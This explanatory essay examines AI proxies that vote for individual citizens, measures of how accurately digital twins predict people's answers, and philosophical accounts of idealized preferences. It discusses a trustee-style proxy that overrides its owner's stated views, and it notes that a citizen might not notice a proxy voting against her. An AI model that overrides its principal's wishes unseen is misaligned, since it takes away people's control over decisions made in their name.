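# AI proxies for citizens' long-term interests, and the hazards of optimizing happiness or suffering

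## What does it mean for an AI to act for a person's long-term interests?

An AI proxy is an AI agent that speaks, votes or decides for one person. Several writers have proposed giving one to every citizen, so that people too busy to follow a legislature could still have a say in each of its decisions. A related proposal would have an AI system maximize a welfare objective, a rule that scores outcomes by how well lives go, for instance by raising happiness or reducing suffering. Both proposals depend on some account of what is good for a person and on an AI's ability to identify it.

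Suppose a pension bill would take another two per cent of a 45-year-old bus driver's pay from next year and give her a larger pension from the age of 67. The driver, Marta, says she is against it because her rent has gone up, so an AI proxy that follows her stated view votes no. But suppose she would support the bill if she saw the projections and had a quiet month to think, because the present scheme will run short just as her nieces start paying into it, and she would find that unfair. This is her reflective preference, meaning what she would want if she were better informed, thinking clearly and given time, and a proxy that acts on it votes yes. Now suppose Marta also has a heart condition and will probably not live much past 70. She would pay in for 22 years and draw the larger pension for three or four. She might know this and still want the bill for her nieces' sake, but a proxy whose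 job is to make her own life go as well as possible votes no.

The two "no" votes have different grounds. A proxy that repeats her opinion would change its vote if she changed her mind, while a proxy that serves her welfare would change its vote if news from her cardiologist meant that a "yes" was now better for her. The phrase "long-term interests" can mean either her reflective preference or her welfare, and people who use it seldom say which they mean.

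Philosophers disagree about what welfare is, and they have three standard theories of it. Hedonism holds that a life goes well only to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, even if she never enjoys it or hears of it. Objective list theories hold that things such as health, knowledge, friendship and freedom are good for a person whether or not she wants them. A hedonist proxy would weigh 22 years of tighter budgets against a few comfortable years. A desire theorist would also count Marta's wish for her nieces. Many desire theorists count only the wishes she would have if well informed, which again brings her welfare close to her reflective preference. If running one's own affairs is on the list of objective goods, then overruling Marta harms her in one respect even when the proxy is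 right about the money.

### Delegates and trustees

People disagreed about whether a representative should obey them or serve their interests long before AI existed. On 3 November 1774, after the sheriffs of Bristol declared him elected to Parliament, Edmund Burke gave a speech disagreeing with the city's other member, who held that his will ought to be "subservient" to the voters' (Bristol Ideas, 2022). A representative who repeats the views of the people represented is called a delegate. Burke wanted to be a trustee, who judges what is best for them even against their stated views. In the text from the University of Chicago Press, he agreed that the voters' wishes should have great weight with him and that he must always prefer their interest to his own, but he would not give up his own judgment: "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment".

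Burke's reasons are also relevant to AI proxies. The editor of Econlib's *Miscellaneous Writings* explains that if politics were only about whose will should prevail, the voters' will clearly should. Burke thought politics was a matter of practical reason, and that good judgment required knowledge available only at the centre of government. An AI proxy weakens the argument about knowledge, since software that can read the pension bill can also explain it to Marta. It could inform her instead of overruling her, if she has time to listen. Burke also served his constituents as part of the nation as a whole. A proxy with a single client has no such mandate, so any concern for the nation has to come from somewhere else.

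According to the editor's note to *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Burke acted on his principle, notably over Irish trade, and caused so much discontent that he could not have won in 1780. He withdrew from the poll and took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham. The editor thinks that Burke was probably right on the issues, but Bristol's voters could still get rid of him. Marta could switch off a proxy that had betrayed her, but only if she noticed, and she has a proxy because she does not follow the votes. Researchers have begun to test language models in both of Burke's roles.

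### The proposals

The modern idea of a representative for each citizen goes back to *A bold idea to replace politicians* (2018), a TED talk by César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning. He argued that democracy suffers from a shortage of attention. In the 114th US Congress, the House considered more than 6,000 bills and the Senate more than 3,000. No voter could study them all, so ordinary direct democracy is naive. Representatives solve this problem by standing in for millions of people at once, but that also makes them obvious targets for anyone who wants to capture the system. Hidalgo proposed a senate with one software senator, or avatar, for each citizen. A citizen would train her avatar on her reading habits, her social media or a psychological test, and choose a prediction algorithm from an open marketplace. She could then let the avatar vote automatically or confirm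 each vote herself.

Hidalgo was more cautious in *Augmented Democracy*, the written questions and answers that accompany the talk. There he described unofficial, non-binding systems in which software predicts how its user would vote on a bill and the user corrects it when it is wrong. He called the software a digital twin, a term that now usually means a language model given a record of one person's answers so that it can answer new questions as that person would. He did not think the technology of the time was ready.

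His best evidence comes from places that tried direct democracy without software agents. Madrid let its citizens decide how to spend some 30 million euros, and only a few proposals drew more than a few dozen votes. A Chilean site that put senate bills to the public for over a decade got a few thousand votes per bill. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a thesis by Gudiño-Rosero (2026) that builds on his work with Hidalgo, adds an argument about choice. Parties offer policies in bundles, and a voter who likes half of a bundle can't vote for only that half. A personal agent could go through it item by item. This argument seems to me stronger because it doesn't depend on turnout. Turnout in Madrid may have been low because people lacked attention or because they lacked interest, and if they lacked interest, a twin would be casting votes for people who have no opinion to predict.

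In *One Person, One Bot*, Liat Lavi (2025) of the Bezalel Academy of Arts and Design proposes that AI agents cast real votes, not just experimental ones. Each citizen would own an agent that reflects her opinions, ethical intuitions and views on public spending, and these agents would vote on every piece of legislation. The owner would decide how much freedom to give her agent and when to step in. Lavi calls the agent a delegate, but she also compares it to a hired lawyer, who brings expertise that the client lacks. Since lawyers do more than repeat what their clients tell them, the agent she describes is also partly a trustee.

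The case for the scheme is that citizens now hand over all their political agency every few years to people who know little about what they want. Lavi acknowledges that crowds are open to manipulation, as are agents that get their information from digital media, so she would keep a constitution that is hard to change, with separate procedures for different orders of law. She answers privacy concerns by saying that armies and banks manage to protect their secrets, and that people care less about political anonymity than they used to. The second reply is weak, because a secret ballot also protects voters from employers and relatives, and spreading power across many bots does not protect them from either. Her most serious worry is that only the powerful could set up the system, and it would take their power away. She answers with a version of Pascal's wager, arguing that a model nobody develops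 has no chance at all. She leaves errors and bias in the agents themselves as problems that others must solve first.

In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe a progression of roles for an AI assistant. At first it only advises a person on donations, candidates and ballot measures. Later it fills in her positions where her past behaviour makes them clear, and asks her where it does not. More speculatively, she authorizes it to vote for her, and in the most extreme version millions of proxies debate and pass laws in one enormous legislature. Schneier and Sanders want voters to be able to tell government more about their preferences. A ballot measure today offers only yes or no, and a popular policy can fail because of a wording mistake and wait years for another vote. Proxies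 could respond to long lists of options, as often as anyone wanted to ask.

The most attractive part of Schneier and Sanders's case is equality. Poorer people vote less, and a minority spread across many districts may never elect anyone. If everybody had an equally good proxy, both disadvantages would shrink. Schneier and Sanders also raise the best objection, which is that people form their political preferences through education, discussion and debate. If Marta has never argued with anyone about pensions, she may have no view for software to discover. If she then accepts the proxy's version as her own, the software will have created the preference it was supposed to predict.

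All of these writers aim mainly at what citizens prefer. The Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that studies how groups can steer AI, comes closer to long-term interests. Its "representative agent" would act in a person's best interest and would model her near-term preferences, her goals and her values separately. If a law would phase out petrol cars, the agent would forecast the cost to her household and weigh it against cleaner air and better health. But the project proposes to judge the agent by whether she could tell its decisions from those she would have made herself. This tests how well the agent serves as her delegate, and an agent could pass while voting against her interests whenever she would have done so.

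### What voters already ask of chatbots

Some voters already ask general-purpose chatbots how to vote. This resembles the advisory stage that Schneier and Sanders describe, though the chatbot usually has much less information about the voter. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that one in ten Dutch citizens planned to take such advice for the parliamentary election of October 2025. It also reports that before the British local elections of May 2026, one voter in seven was open to taking such advice and nearly 5% had done so. In the United States, 8% of adults use chatbots for election information of any kind, according to a Pew Research Center survey, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). In Verasight's poll of 1,000 American adults, *Views on AI in elections* (2026),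 63% were not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate.

People who do ask often do so for the reason Hidalgo gives. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) interviewed Robert Siebelink, a Californian who turned to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, because he could not research all 61 candidates in a single race.

Chatbots seem more likely to recommend a candidate when voters share their views. In October 2026, Yale researchers had about 2,500 weekly chatbot users talk freely with four systems, and 36% of them asked for help choosing a candidate, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *36 % من المشاركين استعانوا بالذكاء الاصطناعي لاختيار مرشحي مجلس الشيوخ*. When users asked for a recommendation without giving their own views, only Grok recommended a candidate with any regularity, in 14% of conversations. Once users had shared their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations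 and Claude in 40%. The study did not measure the quality of the recommendations.

A Princeton audit, CITP Blog's *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), found far lower figures. The researchers sent fixed questions through people's own ChatGPT accounts, and each question on voting advice named one priority, such as the cost of living. ChatGPT named a candidate in 2 of 576 answers before the election and in 34 of 616 a week after it, when the questions were in the past tense. The difference from Yale probably comes from the format, since one sentence about the cost of living gives a chatbot much less information than a conversation does. The researchers, whose results are preliminary, also ran every question with ChatGPT's memory of the user on and off. The 34 recommendations split evenly, 17 with memory and 17 without, so stored information about these people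 made no visible difference to how often they got a recommendation. It should make a difference if a proxy knows its owner.

The quality of chatbots' voting advice is uneven. Before the 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority warned voters not to rely on chatbots for voting advice, because they had recommended two of fifteen parties far too often. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes an American study in which 5.9% of answers about how and when to vote contained errors that could mislead a voter. Anthropic objected that part of the testing may have bypassed Claude's safeguards, and the researchers replied that a separate comparison with the ordinary web version gave similar results. Brazil's electoral court banned chatbot voting advice in March 2026. Erikson thinks the ban goes too far, because the older voting-advice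 websites mostly attract educated people who already follow politics, while a chatbot can start from whatever a voter knows.

### Four steps

Advice leaves the last decision with the voter. A proxy that acted for Marta's long-term interests would have to complete four steps without her, and so would a system with instructions to raise the happiness of a whole country:

1. Infer her interests from her words, her choices and her circumstances.
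2. State those interests as an objective, a rule that gives every outcome a score.
3. Optimize the objective, by finding the vote or policy with the highest score.
4. Combine the results for Marta with the results for everyone else, into one law or one number.

Each step uses the output of the previous one, so errors carry forward. Suppose the system infers from Marta's complaints about rent that she cares most about money in hand. The objective it sets for her is then take-home pay over the next ten years. The proxy optimizes that objective correctly when it votes against the pension bill and, later, against a levy for the cardiac ward she will need.

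When a country averages its proxies' scores, independent errors about individuals largely cancel out, but errors that all the proxies share remain. Suppose a citizen's proxy gives a bill the score s = v + b + e, where v is the bill's true value to her, e is an error specific to her, and b is an error that all the proxies share, perhaps because they run on the same language model. If the individual errors are independent and centre on zero, their average over n people shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so among a million citizens it is about a thousandth of its typical size for one. The shared error b stays the same size however many people are included.

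The Collective Intelligence Project fears something worse, that when millions of agents respond to one another, small errors will grow with every round. It offers no measurements, and whether errors grow or fade would depend on how the agents interact and how often people correct them. Schneier and Sanders favour correction by the owner. The proxy guesses, checks its guess with her, and learns both what she thinks and how often it needs to ask. This is sound for a delegate, because Marta is the authority on her own opinions. But a trustee is supposed to disagree with her now and then, so when she objects to its vote on the pension bill, she may be catching an error about her interests or making the mistake she wanted a trustee to prevent.

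## How accurately can an AI predict what one person would say?

Researchers use digital twins to test how well a language model could serve as one person's delegate. They collect a long record of the person's answers, give a language model some of them, and test whether it can predict the rest. Since 2024 they have done this with several thousand people. Some studies report that twins match people's answers almost as closely as people match their own when asked again, while others report that twins do little better than a model given no information about the person. Much of the disagreement is about how to measure accuracy.

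### How to build and score a twin

One way to build a twin is to give a language model the transcript of a long interview with the person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. The script came from an existing sociological project and ranged from childhood and family to views on current social issues, and a typical transcript ran to about 6,500 words. The researchers put the whole transcript into a language model's prompt, told the model to imitate that person and asked it a question the person had answered elsewhere. They used the same model for every participant and changed only the transcript.

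The other way is to start from questionnaires. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over three sessions. The questions covered personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to risk, games about sharing money and whether the person would buy 40 products at given prices. The prompt for each person's AI twin lists most of these questions with the person's answers, and the researchers keep the rest for testing.

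For multiple-choice questions the score is usually the share of exact matches. For questions on a scale, researchers give partial credit:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

On a scale from 1 to 7, the range is 6, so if Marta answers 5 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. People don't always answer the same way twice, so both teams repeated their questions about two weeks later to measure how well each person matched their own earlier answers. Toubia and colleagues' twins scored 71.72% and the people themselves scored 81.72%, so the twins reached about 88% of human consistency. Random answers scored 59.17% because the measure gives so much partial credit.

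The accuracy score can also be high when the twins miss the differences between people. Suppose three people answer 4, 5 and 6 on the 1 to 7 scale, and all three twins answer 5. The twins are off by 1, 0 and 1, so the average error is two thirds of a point and the accuracy is 0.889, even though the twins' answers don't show that the three people disagree. Correlation measures whether people with higher answers also have twins with higher answers. If the twins instead answer 5, 6 and 7, each is a point too high and accuracy falls to 0.833, but they put the three people in the right order, and the correlation between twins and people is 1. In the first case the correlation can't be calculated because the twins' answers don't vary, and researchers generally count it as zero.

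### The Columbia mega-study

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a team based at Columbia University, used both measures in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the people from Twin-2K-500 back for 19 new studies on subjects including privacy, luxury goods, fairness, news, politics and hiring by algorithm, and 1,784 of them took part in at least one. The researchers preregistered all 19 studies, meaning that they published their plans in advance, including the 164 outcomes they would measure. GPT-4.1 then acted as each person's twin, answering the same questions with that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions in its prompt. For comparison, the team also ran the model with only 14 demographic facts about the person, ran it with no personal information, and generated answers at random.

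| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The long record raised accuracy by only 0.002 over the demographic facts, a difference that chance could easily produce. The model improved on random answers by 0.119 in total, and it achieved 0.105 of that without knowing anything about the person. Nearly nine tenths of the improvement therefore came from knowing how people in general tend to answer. The personal record helped the correlation more, but 0.197 is still low. Its square is about 0.04, so the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people.

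Because GPT-4.1 was already not the latest model, Peng and colleagues also tested GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained further on the survey data. The highest correlation from any setup was 0.232. They then gave the same personal records to a conventional machine-learning method and trained it on up to 650 other people's answers to the question it had to predict, but its correlation stayed below 0.29. This suggests that much of the problem lies in the records. Five hundred answers about someone's personality and spending may contain little information about whether she would accept a job interview by algorithm, and a more capable model can't make up for that lack.

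Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in the twins' answers, the most basic of which they call insufficient individuation. Twins varied less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers differed by 0.175 of the scale from the model's default stance, the answer it gives when told nothing about whom it represents, and by 0.252 from the answers of the person they were supposed to copy. They were closer still, at 0.132, to the answers the model gave from demographic facts alone, which is why the researchers also say the twins stereotype. Even with hundreds of Marta's answers, her twin would mostly respond like the model's idea of a 45-year-old woman with her income and party.

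The twins also showed representation bias: they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate politics. If this held for voting proxies, poorer citizens would get less accurate ones, which would undercut Schneier and Sanders's hope that proxies could make politics more equal. But it may not hold. When Park and colleagues combined interviews with survey answers, the accuracy gaps by education and income were no larger than the gaps in people's own consistency.

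Ideological bias is more serious for a legislature of proxies. The twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, were more willing to pay taxes for everyone's health care, and were more accepting of hiring algorithms and targeted advertising. In the data of Toubia and colleagues, about 45% of the people supported increased deportations, while 74.1% of the twins opposed them. Errors like these do not average out, because they lean the same way for many people. The evidence for this bias is also mixed, since Park and colleagues found almost no partisan lean on 92 political questions.

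The last distortion is hyper-rationality, meaning that twins show too much knowledge and make too few mistakes. In Twin-2K-500, 98.8% of the twins correctly answered how many African countries belong to the United Nations, and instructions to imitate a person did not fix this.

### Why other tests look better

Park and colleagues' results seem to come from a different technology. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) summarizes their earlier figures. Twins built from interviews predicted people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, 0.83 times as accurately as people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For twins built from both interviews and survey answers, the ratio was 0.86. In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues repeated the test with Claude Opus 5.5. The interview twins matched 69.4% of people's answers and the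 combined twins 72.8%, while the people matched 79.5% of their own. Dividing by 79.5% gives ratios of about 0.87 and 0.92.

Such ratios can be high even without any knowledge of the individual. Giving the most common answer to every question would be right 59.3% of the time, which is already 0.75 of the 79.5% consistency that people achieve themselves. How much of the gap between those two percentages the twins close is therefore more informative. The interview twins close half of it and the combined twins two thirds, which is a substantial gain and much better than the mega-study found.

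The main reason is probably that Park and colleagues' questions were closer to the record. Their interviews covered work, family, religion and politics, as does the General Social Survey. The team removed 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated interview questions. Even so, the transcripts contain the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, if a woman mentions that she is a full-time student, the model can infer that she has no supervisor at work. Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects, on which a record offers fewer such clues.

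Park and colleagues also had people play games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Personal information did not help predict their choices. The combined twins missed by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, while guessing the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. A twin can apparently predict a good deal of what someone says without being able to predict what she will do when her money is at stake. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but they revised the paper afterwards.

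The two teams also mean different things by correlation. According to Peng and colleagues, the much higher figures in the original version of Park's study come from correlating across questions for one person, while their own figure comes from correlating across people for one question. Suppose a survey in Marta's town asks whether schools should teach children to read, whether the town should build a stadium and whether bus fares should double. The typical answers are 7, 4 and 1, and Marta answers 6, 4 and 2. A twin that gives the typical answers for everybody correlates perfectly with Marta across the three questions, because its answers rise and fall in step with hers. It would do nearly as well for most of her neighbours. But all the twins answer 1 to the question about fares, so they don't show who in town would accept an increase. Correlating across questions mostly tests whether the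 model understands the questions, while correlating across people tests whether it can tell the people apart.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports both kinds of correlation for the same twins. On the Twin-2K-500 tasks, the correlations within one person's set of answers were medium to large. The correlations across people on a single item were mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than random answers would produce. The correlation across people is the relevant one for a voting proxy, because everyone faces the same question on a bill and a legislature needs to know who is for it and who is against.

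### Tests with newer models

Better models have not clearly solved this. Zhang and Ma tested several models on the Twin-2K-500 tasks, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, and accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. An older version of DeepSeek scored highest. Toubia and colleagues had reached 71.72% with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025.

Kinzinger and Hartmann got better results by changing the data. They built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households for 41 years, and tested three openly available models on 183 questions they had held back. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.590. They measured that correlation across people on each question, so the distinction that separates Peng from Park can't explain it. The questions are again the likelier explanation. The panel covers jobs, families, household equipment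 and how people spend their time, and one answer about such things often settles another. Someone's working hours, for example, probably predict her commute better than her view of a pension bill.

Kinzinger and Hartmann also found that giving the model a person's raw answers worked better than giving it a written summary. A proxy's developer might prefer the summary because Marta could read and correct it, but the proxy would be somewhat less accurate. Marta might not have to talk for very long, however. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, the twins' accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

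A few facts about a person are not enough for even the most recent models to predict accurately what that person would say. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6-sol answer policy questions as 640 invented Koreans, each with a specified sex, age, education, region and life story. Across demographic groups, the simulated answers differed from national survey results by an average of 29 percentage points. Adding life stories to the demographics did not bring the answers any closer to the surveys. The invented people were also too much alike. Two with the same demographic profile picked the same pair of options 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real respondents.

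The same team then built 498 agents from real respondents to a 2017 public consultation on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, using only each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. Among those who took a side, 57% of the real panel wanted construction to resume, compared with 29% to 89% of the agents, depending on which of six models the researchers used. These agents were based on far less information than twins built from two-hour interviews, and the study compared groups, so it can't show how often an agent matched its own respondent. But if a government offered citizens proxies based on a short registration form, its choice of supplier could change the result of a vote.

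### Predicting policy choices and treatment wishes

A proxy that predicts a busy citizen's views imperfectly could still be worth having if it represented her better than whatever does now, usually a party. Gudiño-Rosero, Grandi and Hidalgo tested this in response to the argument that parties force voters to accept policies in bundles. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from Lula's and Bolsonaro's programmes. The researchers trained six language models on the choices and demographic details of half the volunteers, then had the models predict the other half's choices from their demographic details, which included political orientation.

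The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 76.68% of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons with a "bundle rule", which assumes that a left-wing voter always prefers Lula's proposals and a conservative always prefers Bolsonaro's. The models also correctly predicted between 65% and 77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which the rule cannot predict.

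This supports the claim that people's preferences do not follow party lines exactly, but it is weaker evidence that a model can represent an individual. The models had no record of a person's own opinions beyond her political orientation, so two people with the same demographic details would get the same prediction. Some proposals are popular with nearly everyone, and a model that had learned only which proposals those are would also beat the bundle rule. All six models were more accurate for left-wing volunteers than for conservatives and centrists, and for graduates than for people without a degree.

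Doctors have faced a similar problem for much longer. When a patient is too ill to speak, they commonly ask a relative what she would have wanted, and the relative may guess wrong. Bioethicists have proposed patient preference predictors, programs that would estimate her wishes from those of similar patients or from things she wrote or said. Such a program would be useful if it beat the relative's guess or improved it. But an unconscious patient can't object to a wrong prediction, and she may die because of it. Marta can correct her proxy before the next bill, so a voting proxy could reasonably start with lower accuracy, provided she checks how it voted.

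### What an accurate twin would leave out

Toubia and colleagues asked people to imagine a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents the flu but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% refused the vaccine, compared with 4.0% of their AI twins. In Zhang and Ma's tests, refusal rates for the listed models ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%. Psychologists treat the refusals as a sign of omission bias, a tendency to accept a larger harm from doing nothing over a smaller harm from acting.

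The twins wrongly predicted the answers of a large share of these people, but their answers may well have been right as advice, since the vaccine would halve the risk for anyone who was sure to catch the flu. To make the twins more accurate, developers would have to make them refuse the vaccine more often. Peng and colleagues suggest that twins may be more promising as well-informed advisers than as copies of people. The vaccine question shows why someone might want such an adviser, but also that a twin that gives better advice can be worse at standing in for the person.

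A perfectly accurate twin of Marta would vote no on the pension bill, even if her own no came from misreading it. The twin would also need frequent updates. People in Park and colleagues' study changed their answers to about one question in five after two weeks, so a twin built in June might vote in July on an opinion Marta no longer holds. If she wanted her proxy to follow her reflective preference instead, it would have to predict an answer she has never given. Researchers could score that prediction only by giving real people the projections and a quiet month to consider them, then asking them again.

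## Is there a single answer to what a person would want on reflection?

Giving people the facts and a month to think would test a prediction of their reflective preferences only if each person would reach the same answer however they reflected. Suppose Marta would support the pension bill after reading the projections alone, but oppose it after discussing them with other drivers. She would be well informed and unhurried both times, so a proxy voting for her would need some other reason to prefer one result. Philosophers have mostly approached this problem through desire theories of welfare that count only a person's well-informed wishes.

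### The ideal adviser

The American philosopher Peter Railton explains a person's good by imagining an adviser, who is the same person with full and vivid knowledge of their situation and no errors in reasoning. What is good for the person is what this adviser would want them to want, as they are now. For example, if Marta doesn't understand her pension scheme, her adviser would want her to read a leaflet about it, even though the adviser already understands the scheme and doesn't need the leaflet herself.

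Sobel (2009) defends theories of this kind in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. He credits John Stuart Mill with inspiring them, through the idea that the better of two options for a person is the one she prefers once she is fully acquainted with both. Railton added that a person's good must not be "intolerably alienating", so it has to connect with something she can care about. The adviser meets this condition because she starts from Marta's own desires and only learns more.

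The usual reasons for consulting such an adviser are ignorance, haste and weakness of will. Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Someone may also have no desire for pineapple only because they have never tried it, when they would love the taste. A hurried person may choose a clumsy plan when she would have found a simple one with another week's thought. A man who has resolved to stop smoking may badly want a cigarette after dinner, though in a calmer moment he would tell himself not to have it. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that because people can be mistaken, an AI system can't learn what it ought to do just by studying what they choose.

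Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) turned the idea into a goal for a superintelligent AI. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but Yudkowsky calls box B his "volition", and someone who knew where the diamond was would not help Fred by handing him box A. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had matured further together and "were more the people we wished we were". That last condition goes beyond correcting factual mistakes. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because Fred would repudiate the wish if his hatred faded. The full proposal also combines everyone's volitions, which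 raises separate problems.

Yudkowsky did not assume that every volition would be clear. He proposed three rough measures of how far an AI should trust its own extrapolation:

- **Spread** is high when the AI can't predict what the person would want, or when small accidents would change it.
- **Muddle** is high when the person's wishes conflict, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.
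- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. At short distance he would readily agree, and at long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.

Marta's support for the pension bill after a month studying the projections is a short-distance volition. If her proxy predicted that after a thousand years of study she would want all pensions abolished, for reasons she could not follow, the distance would be very long.

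### Why informed wishes should count for more

If something is good for Marta because she wants it, it is not obvious why anyone should consult a better-informed version of her. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, compares this better-informed version to a watch. People replace a watch's battery because there is a correct time and a failing watch may not show it. If the watch's reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong, and a new battery would improve nothing. Similarly, better information makes Marta's desires more reliable only if there is already a right answer for them to match. But then her better-informed desires only help us discover what is good for her, and do not make it good.

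Sobel replies that the adviser needs information to know what each option would be like. He compares this to a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream, in which the testers clear her palate between flavours and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first spoonful. They can do this without any view about which flavour ought to win. A desire that depends on a false picture is, in a sense, not a desire for the real thing. The woman in Sobel's example wants the marriage she imagines, which differs from the one available to her.

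*Normative Reasons* defends idealizing with an analogy to colour. Even if an object's colour depends on how it looks to people, philosophers can specify which viewers and conditions count, such as people with normal sight in daylight. Enoch maintains his objection in his reply to Sobel, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's argument works well for facts about the options. It justifies giving Marta the pension projections, because without them she would be voting on a mistaken idea of the scheme. It gives much less support to making her calmer, kinder or more consistent, since those changes could alter what she cares about without changing her understanding of the bill. Fred's hatred of Steve also differs from his mistake about the boxes, because he may know exactly what killing Steve would involve and still want to do it. Yudkowsky discounts this wish because Fred also wants to be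 a better person. Somebody has to decide that the second wish outranks the first, and although most people would agree that it does, the ice cream test doesn't show why.

### Lives that no adviser can compare

Sobel concedes that his defence weakens when an adviser can't accurately picture the options. Between 1988 and 1995, he, Connie Rosati, David Velleman and Don Loeb had all argued that nobody could accurately picture every life open to them. Sobel's example was a first kiss. To compare all the first kisses she might have had, an adviser would need to experience many of them, but after the first she could no longer experience a kiss as someone who had never kissed anyone. A life of unquestioning faith poses the same problem, because an adviser who has considered every argument against the faith can't know firsthand what it is like never to have doubted.

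An adviser could live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But she would then remember her years of faith as someone who had also spent a lifetime as an atheist, and the memory might no longer attract her as the life once did. A better reply is to require less of the adviser. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis required only accurate powers of imagination. A proxy voting on pensions could need even less, since it has to compare only a few versions of one bill. The objection is much more serious when someone is choosing a whole way of life.

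Velleman raised a different difficulty: the result may depend on how someone presents the facts. Marta's proxy could tell her that she will probably draw the larger pension for three or four years, show her this on a graph, or describe what a few comfortable summers meant to a retired driver with the same heart condition. All three could be accurate, and each might move her differently. A standard of "full information" doesn't settle which one the proxy should use. The proxy could present the facts in several ways and see whether her view holds. If it changes each time, she has learned that her preference is weaker than she thought, but she still has no answer about the bill.

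Some choices also change the person who makes them. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative when it teaches someone what she could not have learned without it and changes what she wants. Having a first child is the standard example. Beforehand, a woman can't know what it will be like for her, and afterwards she may judge the choice by preferences she formed through having the child. An ideal adviser would have to use her preferences from before the birth or from after it, and the ideal adviser theory gives no reason for using either.

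She could ask people who have already made the choice. Sobel points out that nobody finds it alienating to ask local people which restaurants are good. That works because a meal doesn't change a visitor's tastes much. But parents may be glad they had children and her childless friends glad they didn't, because each group has come to want the life it has. Paul suggests that in such cases a person can decide whether she wants to discover what the new life would be like. This is sensible advice for her, but it does little to help a proxy predict which life she would prefer.

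### The same arguments in a different order

Suppose Samuel, who is 30, is deciding whether to leave the strict religious community he grew up in. He has two folders to read. The folder for staying contains members' accounts of how they look after one another, a defence of their doctrines, and an argument that people can see the worth of some commitments only if they stop reconsidering them. The folder for leaving contains accounts by former members, criticism of the doctrines, and an argument that people feel they belong in any close group, whatever its members believe.

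The folder Samuel reads first will affect how he reads the other. If he starts with the case for staying, the former members will seem to him to have given up too early. If he starts with the case for leaving, he will attribute the members' contentment to the group's closeness.

A simple model shows how this can lead to two settled views. Samuel's score starts at 0 and is positive when he leans towards staying and negative when he leans towards leaving. Each folder moves his score 6 points towards the side it supports, but only 3 points if he already leans the other way.

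- If he reads the case for staying first, his score is 0 + 6 − 3 = 3, and he stays.
- If he reads the case for leaving first, his score is 0 − 6 + 3 = −3, and he leaves.

Rereading moves the two results further apart. If Samuel goes through both folders again, in either order, his score goes from 3 to 6 or from −3 to −6, so more time only makes him surer. Either way, he has read every page and believed nothing false, and he would say that he had thought the matter through.

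The best reply is that an order effect is simply a mistake, and that a clear-thinking Samuel wouldn't make it. For beliefs about facts this is largely right. Suppose he wants to know whether the community's founder really wrote a certain letter, and he has two independent pieces of evidence. Probability theory gives the rule

odds after = odds before × R₁ × R₂

where each R is how many times more likely that piece of evidence would be if the founder wrote the letter than if he didn't. If Samuel starts at even odds and the two ratios are 3 and ½, he ends at odds of 1.5 to 1 whichever he considers first, because the order of multiplication makes no difference. If he ends up somewhere else, he has made an error, and a proxy could correct it.

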